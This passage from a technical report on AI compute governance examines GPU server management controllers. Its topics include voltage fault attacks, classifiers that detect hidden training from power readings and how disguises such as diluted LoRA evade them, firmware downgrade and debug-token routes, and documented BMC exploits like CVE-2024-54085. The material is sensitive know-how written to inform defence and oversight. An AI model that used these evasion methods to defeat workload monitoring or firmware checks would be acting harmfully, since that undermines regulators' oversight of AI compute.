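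Chen and Oswald doubt that signatures and filters are enough, since a later flaw in the BMC could give an attacker access to the bus again. They recommend preventing destructive voltages with a regulator that has a maximum built into its hardware. They also want the CPU to monitor its own supply from inside its package to guard against low voltages, because SGX's attestation doesn't cover the BMC's firmware or the board's wiring. This matters for chip governance because a remote party could receive a valid report from a processor whose voltage an attacker controlled.

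### Has anyone done this to a data-center GPU?

Nobody appears to have publicly shown a BMC corrupting the work of a data-center GPU. The closest experiments used the host. Qiu and colleagues used NVIDIA's driver to change the voltage and clock speed of three commodity NVIDIA GPUs, including the GTX 1650, a consumer card. They found that a high frequency and a low voltage can be a bad match even when both are within their permitted ranges.

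Random faults did little harm. They reduced the accuracy of four image-recognition networks on the GTX 1650 by 1.9 to 6.8 percent. Qiu and colleagues then worked out which calculations mattered most and timed the faults to hit them. Accuracy fell by 64.5 percent on average, and 67.9 percent of targeted attempts against LeNet-5, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, produced the wrong answer that the attackers had chosen. All the attacks were on models already in use, so they provide little evidence about how faults would affect the training of a large model.

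The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an earlier attack of this type, "overdrive", which also started from the host. It notes that neural networks tolerate faults well but encryption does not. This is a problem for chip governance because a GPU with an unsteady voltage might keep running a model acceptably while making errors in the signatures that attestation depends on.

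An attack through the BMC would need an electrical route to the GPU's voltage regulators, and regulators that accept harmful settings. NVIDIA's documented power-limit commands take a value in watts, not volts, but this is only weak evidence against such an attack because documentation can omit a connection. Supermicro's manual for the X11SSL-CF did not mention the jumpers that connected the board's voltage regulator to the PMBus, which Chen and Oswald found by inspecting the board. A similar inspection of an HGX baseboard could probably settle the question. Until someone publishes one, corruption of a GPU through its BMC remains a plausible but undemonstrated risk.

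### Can sensor readings show what a chip is doing?

A separate problem is whether anyone outside the company should believe the BMC's readings. Regulators want to know whether a GPU is training a model or only running an existing one (inference), and power use reveals a good deal about that. To train on a piece of text, a model first processes it, as in inference, and then does about twice that much computation to calculate how its weights should change. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

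In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary GPU readings can reveal training. They recorded nine signals once a second, all of which every recent NVIDIA GPU provides, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, a classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways. Accuracy averaged 95.2 percent against disguises that were new to the classifier, but dropped to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

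All of these figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that this requires the monitor to read the counters from a source the owner cannot alter. The GPU must also sign the readings with a key held in hardware, in a way that stops the owner from replaying old ones, and the monitoring software must be attested. Without these protections, an owner with full rights on the host can return false numbers.

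They took their readings through the host. A BMC can also report each GPU's power, temperature and total energy use without the host's help. This is a real improvement for a cloud company that wants to check on a customer, because the customer's software does not handle the BMC's reports. It does not solve the problem for a regulator who wants to check on the cloud company, because the company owns both the host and the BMC.

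### Measuring an H200 from the outside

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp tried to avoid relying on the owner's readings. They clamped a current probe around the cables powering an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a GPU on a plug-in card. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it needs no data from the GPU or the server's software. They recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

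The 930 genuine recordings cover 17 open-weight language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three forms of training. When tested on models it had not been trained on, their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training".

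The GPU's current reveals training mostly when the GPU updates the model's weights. This step seems to depend more on memory speed than on computation, and the current dips while it lasts. The pattern is slow enough that accuracy was still 95 percent at 38,000 samples a second instead of ten million.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference using four methods. They split the weight update into small pieces, throttled the work, mixed real training steps with decoy inference ("dilution"), or combined dilution with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier caught.

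| Disguise | Classifier trained on honest recordings only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The extra rule looks for the brief dip that even a well-hidden weight update leaves. It works very well, but Gargiulo and Kulp devised it for this particular disguise, so the 48 to 88 percent is a better guide than the 98 percent to a method nobody has thought of yet. In the four models for which they report the slowdown, disguised training ran 28 to 69 percent slower than ordinary training of the full model.

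The study has other limits. It used one GPU, while a large training run uses thousands that constantly exchange data, and Gargiulo and Kulp leave other devices to future work. Its inference recordings show models reading text but not writing it, although writing is a large part of what a chatbot does. Producing text one word at a time is usually limited by memory speed, as the weight update seems to be, so a busy chatbot might be harder to tell from a training run than these figures imply. Finally, an H200 NVL gets its power through a cable that a probe can fit around. GPUs on an HGX baseboard get theirs through the board, so an auditor would need a different kind of sensor there, or NVIDIA's help in adding one.

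### A BMC's reading compared with a meter's

A BMC and an outside probe measure some of the same electricity, but the probe records far more detail. In the diluted LoRA recordings, the weight update takes up about 1 percent of the five seconds, or 50 milliseconds. The reporting periods that NVIDIA lists for the DGX B200's power management run from 1,000 to 2,000, apparently in milliseconds, and the values for each GPU are averages. Averaging over a second would nearly hide the brief dip in power during the update. Even a BMC that nobody has tampered with could therefore miss what the probe detects, although the BMC covers all eight GPUs at no extra cost.

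The larger difference is that an owner who has altered the BMC's firmware can make it report any figure, including readings recorded during earlier permitted work. To fool the auditor's own probe, the owner has to tamper with it or change what the GPU does, which slows the GPU's work. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the probe would need its own protection. The auditor would also need physical access to the servers and probably a continuous presence on site.

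An ordinary electricity meter on the server's mains supply is a cheaper instrument that can still expose some false power readings, if the falsification is crude. NVIDIA's DGX B300 manual gives sample readings for a nearly idle server, with 1,444 watts for the motherboard side and 736 for the GPU baseboard, out of a total of 2,181. Of the baseboard's share, the eight GPUs account for 513 watts and its fixed parts for 222. These numbers agree to within a watt or so, as accurate readings should, but a BMC programmed to falsify its readings could make them agree just as well. If the BMC reported these idle figures while each GPU was drawing 700 watts, the meter would read about 5,000 watts more than the reported total, even after allowing for losses in the power supplies.

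The same meter could not show how the server divides its power among its parts, and it would be little help if the owner admits to running the GPUs hard but says the work is inference. To check that claim, an auditor needs the fast pattern in the power draw as well as the total. Gargiulo and Kulp measured this pattern right at the card. They did not test whether it is still detectable at the mains cable, after the power supplies have smoothed the current and seven other GPUs have added their own patterns.

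## Can a management controller put altered firmware on a GPU?

An owner would have to replace the VBIOS to raise a power limit stored in it or to remove a license check that the chip's maker had added there. New VBIOS files are normally delivered through the BMC on NVIDIA's AI servers, so getting a file to the GPU is easy. Getting the GPU to run a file that NVIDIA never signed is much harder, and there seems to be no public case of it on a current AI GPU. It is easier to skip an update or go back to an older version that still has a valid signature.

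### Updating the GPUs in a DGX B200

In NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200, the administrator first stops all work on the GPUs, because GPU activity, even running nvidia-smi, can prevent the VBIOS update. NVIDIA also warns that a heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable. The administrator then runs NVIDIA's update tool, nvfwupd, with the BMC's address and a BMC login. The tool lists the installed versions next to the new ones.

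She updates the BMC first and restarts it, then updates the motherboard tray. For the GPU tray, she sends the BMC one package, addressed to the whole tray. It contains new firmware for the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips, an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip on the board) and several small security chips. The server updates them in parallel. If the machine's VBIOS is too old, she has to install an intermediate version first, because NVIDIA changed the VBIOS's data layout and updating directly might fail.

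At this point the new VBIOS is in the GPUs' flash memory, but the GPUs are still running the old one. A power cycle starts the new version, but it isn't enough for the security chips. For those, NVIDIA tells administrators of the DGX H100 and H200 to cut mains power by unplugging every power supply.

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B300 gives nearly the same routine, but the final power cycle also returns the BMC to its factory settings, with "admin" as both user name and password. NVIDIA tells the administrator to set a new password straight afterwards. Until that happens, anyone who can reach the BMC over the network can log in with a published password.

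Although these updates go through the BMC, the server has to be on. In its firmware guide for the DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) asks administrators to make sure the host's operating system has started before they update the VBIOS. According to a *PowerEdge* support note, Dell's BMC cannot list the parts of an H100 baseboard while the server is off, so an update attempted then may fail.

On the H100 and H200, an administrator can update GPU firmware from the host as well as through the BMC. On servers that combine NVIDIA's Grace CPUs with its GPUs, such as the GB200, NVIDIA lists the BMC as the only route for GPU firmware updates. On the GB300, according to Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, uploading the HMC firmware package automatically updates the processors and GPUs too.

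### How the file crosses the board

NVIDIA's manuals for eight-GPU servers name the parts involved but don't draw the route between them. For a smaller design, the MGX GH200, NVIDIA's *MGX C2 Grace SuperChip and MGX GH200* does give it. The VBIOS goes from the BMC to the FPGA and then to a security chip that guards the GPU's firmware, which takes about a minute. With the HMC added, the likely route on an H100 baseboard is:

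1. The administrator's tool uploads the package to the BMC.
2. The BMC passes it to the HMC.
3. The HMC sends the VBIOS across the board to the security chip.
4. The security chip checks the VBIOS and writes it to flash memory.
5. After a power cycle, the GPU makes its own check and starts the new firmware.

Two standards from DMTF, which also publishes Redfish, govern the messages inside the server. One of them, the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), carries the messages. *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases*, a DMTF document, compares MCTP to TCP/IP on the internet, but for communication "inside the box". MCTP gives each component an address, splits long messages into pieces and reassembles them. It can run over several kinds of wiring, including PCIe and the slow two-wire buses that boards use for sensors.

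The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what the messages mean. In its firmware-update part, type 5, an "update agent" offers new firmware to a "firmware device". NVIDIA's *Upgrading BlueField Software Components Using PLDM* notes that the agent is typically the server's BMC. *PLDM Firmware Update (Type 5)*, a tutorial for developers, lists GPUs among the firmware devices and says that these devices verify, apply and activate the firmware.

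The signature check therefore does not need an honest BMC, though how good the check is depends on the maker of each device.

Other makers can use the same standards. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* specifies MCTP for managing both plug-in GPUs and large GPU baseboards. Xilinx's *PLDM IFWI Update* describes how a BMC can update firmware over PLDM on AMD's Alveo MA35D, which is not one of AMD's Instinct AI GPUs. For the older Instinct MI210 and MI250, AMD (2025) provides an update tool that runs on the host. The tool comes with several firmware versions, from the original release to the fifth maintenance update, and installs the newest by default. Neither guide covers AMD's newer Instinct GPUs.

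### Two checks on the H100

One of the two pieces of hardware that check an H100's firmware is a security chip on the board, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust (ERoT). According to replies in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this chip controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware and handles updates to it. The chip also starts before the GPU and checks the GPU's first firmware before loading it.

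The other is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), inside the GPU. Its first instructions are in read-only memory, so no update can change them. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the internal root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU generations that include the H100 and the B200. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host, and no other firmware may run until the FSP has begun the chain of checks.

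If a hostile BMC sent an altered VBIOS to an H100, the external chip should reject it. If someone got around that chip, perhaps by opening the server and rewriting the flash memory directly, the FSP should reject the altered code at the next start. The attacker would then have disabled the GPU but not changed what it does.

A forum thread is weaker evidence than a specification, but the kernel documentation for developers of the GPU's driver supports the part about the FSP. NVIDIA's *Security* page for the DGX B200 also describes a "Secure Flash" feature, meant to keep unsigned and unverified firmware out of the system's flash memory. NVIDIA encrypts the system's firmware as well, which makes it harder to study for flaws. The component that checks the firmware's signature, or a more trusted one, decrypts it.

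The external chip, or ERoT, may play a smaller part in newer machines. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL Update Examples* lists firmware for a tray's ERoTs on the BMC, the HMC, the CPUs and the FPGA, but none for the four GPUs. For the compute tray in NVIDIA's newest rack system, *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* lists ERoTs only for the BMC and the HMC. A chip could be on the board but missing from the list. But if these GPUs rely only on their internal check, no second check would stop altered firmware that exploits a flaw in it.

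Some GPU firmware never goes through the BMC. Each time the GPU's driver starts, it gives the FSP the location of further firmware in the host's memory, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a signature and a public key. The FSP verifies and runs this firmware, which then verifies and starts GSP-RM, the larger program that manages the GPU. An attacker could sign altered code and send the matching public key, so the FSP also needs a way to check that the key is NVIDIA's, for example against a value fixed in the chip. The kernel documentation does not explain that step.

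### Four things a hostile BMC could try

The checks differ a good deal depending on what the BMC, or its owner, is trying to do.

| Act | What should stop it | Where that check runs | What the public documents cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a genuine update | The login | BMC | The full procedure |
| Skipping an update | Nothing in the server | A remote party can only detect it | Version checks in attestation |
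| Installing an older signed version | A comparison of version stamps | Apparently the receiving device | How to override it |
| Installing an older signed version | A minimum version held in fuses | ERoT, and perhaps the GPU | Fuses for other chips, but not a minimum for GPUs |
| Installing code NVIDIA never signed | The signature check | ERoT and GPU on the H100 | The order of the checks, in outline |

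Delivering a genuine firmware update is ordinary maintenance, and an intruder who did it would mostly improve the owner's security. At worst, the intruder could interrupt the GPUs' work with a badly timed update or leave a component unusable.

### Skipping an update

A signature check cannot make an owner install new firmware. The owner can leave the package uninstalled, or a BMC with altered firmware can accept the package, discard it and report that the update succeeded. On a GB200, the host cannot bypass such a BMC, because NVIDIA lists no way to update GPU firmware from the host.

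Even where firmware can be updated from the host, the update can conflict with other protections. Another of Dell's *PowerEdge* support notes describes an update for an H100's external root of trust that fails because Secure Boot on the host blocks the direct hardware access the update needs. Dell's remedy is to turn Secure Boot off.

Owners can skip firmware updates, which is a serious problem for any plan to add a guarantee to chips already in use. NVIDIA could write and sign a VBIOS with a location check, but a smuggler could simply not install it, as with the company's optional location software, and the chips would keep working with their old firmware. The security module that CNAS proposed would block a chip whose firmware was out of date, but only if the chip was built with the module. For older chips, NVIDIA might have to require the update for something owners want, such as support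 for new software.

A remote party can at least check whether a GPU has the update. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a VBIOS version comparison among the results of GPU attestation, and the BMC cannot forge the GPU's signature on the attestation report.

### Going back to an older version

Operators sometimes have good reason to return to older firmware, for example when a new release makes their machines crash, and NVIDIA supports this. Installing an older package on a GB300 can fail with a message that the package's "comparison stamp", a number used to tell which version is newer, is too low. NVIDIA tells administrators to try again with a force option turned on. The option covers the whole compute tray, whose package includes the GPUs' firmware.

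The version comparison therefore prevents accidental downgrades but does little to stop an administrator who wants the old version. On the Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA requires the force option to downgrade the BMC and compute trays, while the switch trays allow downgrades by default. NVIDIA's GB200 manual includes the force option in its standard example of a firmware update, so an administrator who copied that example could install an older package without seeing the warning.

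A stronger protection uses fuses, which are bits in a chip that can change once and never change back. The maker gives each firmware release a security version number and raises it when a release fixes a flaw that matters. The device then applies a rule like this:

install only if the signature is valid and security version ≥ minimum in the fuses

Suppose releases A and B both have security version 1, and release C, which fixes a serious flaw, has version 2. While the minimum is 1, the device accepts all three. Once the fuses set the minimum to 2, the device rejects A and B, even though their signatures are still valid, and accepts only C and later releases with version 2 or higher. An option in the update message should not change this, because it cannot reset a fuse.

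NVIDIA uses such fuses in its external root-of-trust chips. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, written for the switch trays of GB200-type racks, describes the signed report that each chip can produce. The report covers the security version of the protected firmware, the fuses that set the minimum version, and a second set of fuses that NVIDIA can use to revoke signing keys, for example after a theft. The document lists BMCs, FPGAs, NVSwitches and x86 CPUs as the protected components, so it does not show how the same protection works on a GPU. NVIDIA's update manuals for the GB300 and Vera Rubin systems also do not give a minimum security version for GPU firmware or explain whether the force option would bypass one.

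Raising the minimum security version can also be a separate step from installing the update. NVIDIA's release notes for the BMC in its switch trays mention a new function for setting the minimum security version of all components to 1. If GPUs work similarly and the owner has to take that step, an owner who wants to keep the old firmware available can skip it.

Preventing a return to older firmware matters for Petrie's minimal licensing scheme, which would reach existing chips as a firmware update. An owner might install the version with licensing to satisfy an inspector and then go back to the old one. To block this, NVIDIA would have to give the new version a higher security number and ensure that installing it raised the minimum number the GPU accepts.

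The firmware that the driver supplies raises a similar problem, and here the owner may not need the BMC. The host sends this firmware to the GPU at every start, so an owner can choose an older driver with older signed firmware. A limit placed in GSP-RM would work only if the GPU itself enforced a minimum firmware version.

### Debug tokens and signing types

Engineers who develop or repair hardware sometimes need to run test firmware or inspect a chip in ways its normal protections block. NVIDIA uses debug tokens for this, which are generally signed files that each relax some of these protections on one particular device. In the switch trays, the token's data include the device's serial number and a random number, which should keep anyone from using a token on another machine or reusing an old one.

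A BMC administrator can probably deliver a token, as with firmware, but should not be able to create one without NVIDIA's help. However, an attacker could obtain a genuine token under a pretext or steal the key that signs tokens. A valid token might let them run code that a production device would normally reject.

NVIDIA's guide for the GB200 suggests that a debug token can have effects that remain after the token is removed. As a security requirement, the operator must remove the token after use and erase the stored settings and data of the BMC, the HMC and the CPUs, presumably because anything running during the debugging session could have left files or settings behind. A regulator could not assume that this erasure had happened, because the operator carries it out.

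The external root-of-trust chips keep evidence of debugging. On the switch trays, their signed reports show whether a debug token is installed now, whether one has been installed before, and how many times. A verifier could use that count to choose which machines to inspect. GPU attestation includes a debug status, but NVIDIA's list of GPU claims doesn't describe a count.

A signing type is a simpler label that separates production firmware, whose packages NVIDIA marks "prod-signed", from firmware signed for other purposes. On the GB200, an administrator can request the signing type of the BMC's and the HMC's firmware. A root-of-trust chip protects each component, but the answer reaches the administrator through the BMC, which could change it if the BMC's own firmware were hostile. Supermicro's experience shows that a BMC's firmware checks can fail.

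### Settings that bypass the need for new firmware

The GB200 also has a hardware write-protect setting, meant to prevent unauthorized changes to "critical system components". NVIDIA recommends turning it on after an update. An administrator controls the setting and checks its state through the BMC, so it can help against accidents, and perhaps against an intruder on the host who has no BMC login. It does not protect against the BMC's administrator, who can turn it off, make a change and turn it on again. A BMC with altered firmware could also report that protection was on when it was off.

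Write protection would be more useful to a regulator if changing the switch required a signed instruction from someone other than the owner, or if the root-of-trust chip recorded every change. NVIDIA's GB200 manual describes neither arrangement.

A GPU also has settings that change its behavior without changing its firmware. The Linux kernel documentation calls them "knobs". They include confidential computing, memory error correction, and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The FSP provides a way to read and change them. Each knob has one value for the current session and another, kept in the GPU's permanent storage, that takes effect at the next start.

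If a maker built a limit on chip-to-chip links as one of these knobs, a valid firmware signature would not show that the limit was in force. The GPU would also have to check that anyone changing the setting had permission, and include the setting's value in its attestation report. The kernel documentation describes how the host's driver reads one knob, but not what the BMC can change or what permission a change requires.

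### Getting from the BMC to the HMC

In March 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its eight-GPU Hopper boards that could let someone with administrator rights on one management controller, the BMC, gain administrator rights on the other, the HMC. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. The attack requires high privileges but is not complex. Its listed effects include running code, stopping the system and tampering with data. The entry classifies the weakness as unsafe debug access, meaning that debugging functions expose something to people who should not have access to it.

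GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists HGX firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported that NVIDIA had released security updates for the flaw. OpenCVE's entry records no known use of the flaw in attacks.

A BMC administrator can already send the HMC many requests, such as to report temperatures or install a package. Administrator rights on the HMC go further, because an attacker who can run code there can change how it carries out those requests. The altered HMC could report false readings for all eight GPUs, discard firmware updates or hide entries in its log. Even an uncompromised BMC would then pass on false information. Replacing the BMC, or installing clean firmware on it, would not remove code hidden in the HMC.

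Some proposals would give servers a BMC that a regulator trusts. If that BMC still gets its information about the GPUs from the HMC, the regulator has to trust the HMC as well.

An attacker who controls the HMC does not gain the key for signing GPU firmware. A device needs only the public key to check a signature, so neither the HMC nor the GPU has a reason to hold the private key. The attacker could repeatedly send an altered VBIOS, but the external chip and the FSP should reject it each time. To change what the GPU does, the attacker would need another flaw, either in one of those checks or in the firmware the checks protect.

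An owner trying to evade a rule has a reason not to update, because a board left on version 1.5.0 remains vulnerable and the owner already has the administrator rights that the attack requires. Whether the owner could return a patched board to 1.5.0 depends on whether NVIDIA raised the HMC's minimum security version along with the fix.

### Flaws in the VBIOS itself

NVIDIA disclosed a second Hopper flaw at the same time. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), a tenant, meaning a customer who rents the GPU, could write to an unsupported setting and put the GPU into a bad state, causing denial of service. The flaw has a severity score of 6.8. The attack does not start from the BMC, but it shows that a signed VBIOS can have flaws that its signature does not prevent.

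A flaw published in September 2025 bears more directly on whether GPU firmware can be altered. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a VBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access on HGX and DGX machines. It affects Hopper firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0. Debug access can be very powerful because engineers use it to inspect and control a chip from the inside. However, the only stated effect here is denial of service, and the severity score is 4.2, partly because the attack is difficult. The score also allows for a small effect on data integrity. These effects fall short of running a new VBIOS, but the flaw suggests that an attacker might go around the signature check instead of breaking it.

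NVIDIA has continued to fix security problems in its newer GPU trays. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists resolved "v1.4.30 security vulnerabilities" without naming them. NVIDIA's notes on GPU-tray version 1.5.10 mention further security updates in similarly general terms. Neither description shows whether a flaw was in the HMC, the VBIOS or another part of the tray.

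The same notes describe ordinary bugs that an auditor could mistake for tampering. After a brief communication failure, the HMC could leave a device out of its records, so the device's firmware version, temperature and power readings were missing. Another bug could make the firmware inventory keep reporting a network chip as healthy after the chip had entered recovery mode. An auditor who found a missing GPU reading or a false health report would have to rule out bugs like these before accusing the owner of cheating.

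## How have attackers taken over management controllers?

The owner of a server has a login for its BMC. An attacker has to steal or guess a password, or find a flaw in the BMC's software that lets them in without one. Researchers have published such flaws since at least 2013, and in 2025 the US government confirmed for the first time that attackers were using one.

Public reports describe many more flaws in BMCs than break-ins. More than 80,000 BMCs can be reached from the internet, though most still require a password. Researchers have taken over some models in the laboratory. Confirmed attacks outside the laboratory are rare, perhaps partly because, as NVIDIA notes, BMCs often run outside a company's normal security monitoring.

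Much of the research comes from companies that sell protection for BMCs. Manufacturers usually release patches for the particular flaws these companies report, which suggests the reports are accurate, but there is more reason to doubt the companies' predictions about what attackers will do next.

### One company's firmware in many brands of server

Server makers that buy MegaRAC firmware from AMI also get its flaws. They often put their own names on it, so a buyer may not know that servers from two competing brands run the same firmware.

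*Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* is the third in a series of disclosures about MegaRAC by Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products. The first, in December 2022, included a built-in login with full rights and a way to run code on the BMC through Redfish. The second followed in 2023. Eclypsium reported that an attacker could use those flaws over the network or from an already compromised host, and that some gave control of the BMC without a login. MegaRAC's source code has also leaked. Moore lists the leak under 2021 and connects it with a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx. It is much easier to look for flaws in source code than in finished firmware.

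A fix reaches servers through the same supply chain as the flaw. AMI corrects its code and sends the correction to the server makers. Each maker adds it to its own version of the code, tests it on its own boards and releases an update, which the owner still has to install. When Eclypsium published the 2023 flaws, server makers and large cloud companies were still working out which of their products had them.

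NVIDIA tried to shorten this delay when its researchers found flaws in MegaRAC. While AMI was still preparing the official CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, NVIDIA issued its own so that its customers could act sooner. Few owners have a supplier that checks another company's firmware this closely. Fixes can also be faulty, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes one such case involving Supermicro's signature checks.

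### From the BMC to the host

NVIDIA buys some of its server firmware from other companies, and its researchers test that firmware by attacking it. They presented their study of MegaRAC at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, according to Moore's timeline. They had no source code, so they worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do something its maker did not intend.

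Some of the flaws were elementary. The BMC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the key alongside them. An undocumented function let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running BMC program. A more serious mistake in the login code let someone without a password run code on the BMC during a login attempt. The firmware also lacked several protections that are standard on modern computers, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory. NVIDIA says their absence made the exploits much easier to write.

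The researchers then used the BMC to take over the host. Through the remote console, they changed how the host started and got a command line on its operating system without any of that system's passwords. Secure Boot was off on this machine. If it had been on, an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC, unless a password protected the BIOS settings.

The other way used a function in the firmware, instead of the console, to let the BMC write directly to the flash chip holding the host's start-up firmware and settings. The team changed the stored settings, turned Secure Boot off and confirmed that this worked. A password on the BIOS menu would probably not have helped, since the BMC never went through the menu.

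An intruder who controls an AI server's host could copy a model's weights if the disk is unencrypted, as it was on the test machine, or send false GPU readings to any monitoring program running on the host. NVIDIA's study does not include an attack on a GPU, though. Even with control of the host, an intruder cannot make an H100 accept firmware that NVIDIA never signed.

### CVE-2024-54085

The best-known MegaRAC flaw is CVE-2024-54085, an authentication bypass that lets an attacker in without a login. Eclypsium disclosed it on March 11, 2025.

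The flaw is in the Redfish Host Interface, the private link over which a server's host can send Redfish commands to the BMC. The BMC accepted requests from the host without a password, but it identified them by information in the request itself, which the sender could falsify. An outsider could therefore pose as the host and gain full administrator rights.

AMI gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The *July 2 Advisory* from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, lists MegaRAC versions 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4 as vulnerable and versions 12.7 and 13.5 as fixed.

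An intruder who used this flaw would have the administrator's documented powers over the server, including turning it off, setting its power limits and updating its firmware. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* adds that the intruder could make thousands of servers restart endlessly, and that operators could not stop this without going to the machines. That seems plausible where a site's BMCs share a network, because it takes little more than ordinary power commands. Eclypsium also mentions voltages that destroy hardware, but Chen and Oswald found that whether this is possible depends on how the maker wired the particular board.

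On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw on the list. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, federal agencies had until July 16 to fix the flaw or stop using the affected product. The deadline was 127 days after the disclosure.

Attackers were exploiting BMCs before the first BMC flaw appeared in CISA's catalog. CISA started the catalog only in 2021, and Moore dates the criminal use of BMCs to several years earlier. Attackers used a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO, which Moore calls the most exploited iLO bug of all, and in 2018 they installed the JungleSec ransomware on servers through their BMCs.

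Very little is public about the attacks that led to the 2025 listing. Neither CISA's entry nor Eclypsium's account identifies the attackers or victims or gives the number of incidents. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw in a real attack, but it does not show whether the intruders wanted to spy, extort money or destroy machines, or whether they accessed an AI server.

The number of machines at risk is also uncertain. Censys found 4,110 exposed devices that seemed to run MegaRAC, judging by security certificates that AMI appeared to have issued. Censys could not see their firmware versions, so some may already have had the fix. But the count would miss devices whose maker had replaced AMI's certificate with its own, and every BMC on a closed network.

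### Did GPU servers have the flaw?

Reports on CVE-2024-54085 list HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, among the affected models. NVD's record lists AMI's firmware and nine products from NetApp, a data storage company, but nothing from HPE. It does not list NVIDIA's DGX machines either, although some of their Redfish commands contain AMI's name.

A model's absence from that list is weak evidence that it was safe. The flaw is in MegaRAC, so a server that ran a vulnerable version probably had it, even if the model wasn't listed. The Cray XD670 is a likely example, and there could be other GPU servers whose makers never publicized the connection.

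Eclypsium argues that AI data centers are attractive targets because a training run can cost millions of dollars and take weeks. The reasoning is sound, but Eclypsium gives no example of an attack on an AI data center.

### How many BMCs can a stranger reach?

The most widespread weakness is part of the IPMI standard, and the security researcher Dan Farmer described it in 2013. When someone starts to log in with a valid account name, the BMC sends back a hash, a value calculated from the account's password, before the person has shown that they know the password. The recipient can then test guesses against the hash on another computer. The wrong guesses never reach the BMC, so it cannot lock the account. IPMI 2.0 requires this step, so a manufacturer cannot remove it and still follow the standard. A long random password remains very hard to guess, but many BMCs have short or common ones.

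In 2026, Moore, who heads the security company runZero, scanned the public internet and a large sample of company networks to measure how common this and other weaknesses were. Moore's slides contain two sets of totals for the internet. The table uses the set with 125,430 devices because only that set includes the share that an attacker could enter without a password.

| | Public internet | Company networks |
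|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Disclosed a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| No password needed, flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| No password needed, with Moore's new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The last row counts devices that Moore judged easy to break into, whether or not anyone had done so. The new flaws raise the internet figure more than elevenfold, and an owner who had followed all earlier advice on patching could still have a device in that row.

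The other set of totals has 126,151 devices on the internet. Of these, 40,634 answered IPMI, and 24,129 of those (59 percent) disclosed a hash, compared with 46 percent in the set used for the table. The two sets differ by only 721 devices overall but by more than 10,000 in the number that answered IPMI, so Moore must have counted that group differently. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers can* gives a third set of figures, with 86,000 exposed BMCs and 120,000 internal devices.

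The larger set included 27,796 decoys set up to attract and study attackers. Moore counted them in the total but did not test them, which makes the internet look safer than it is. If the set in the table has about as many decoys, 29.5 percent of its real devices need no password, almost the same share as on company networks.

For the flaws that were already known, the same correction gives 2.5 percent on the internet and 8.3 percent inside companies. Moore attributes the lower internet rates to survivor bias, because when a BMC with a well-known flaw is on the public internet, an attacker soon breaks in or the owner repairs or disconnects it. The corrected figures fit this explanation well, since the gap is wide for old flaws, which attackers and owners have had years to act on, and disappears when the count includes flaws that hardly anyone knew about.

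The company figures matter more for a large AI data center, which is unlikely to put its BMCs on the internet. An intruder who got into the management network by some other route could get a password hash from nearly half the devices. The sample may not be typical, however, since companies that keep an inventory of their BMCs probably take better care of them than other companies do.

### An exposed GPU provider

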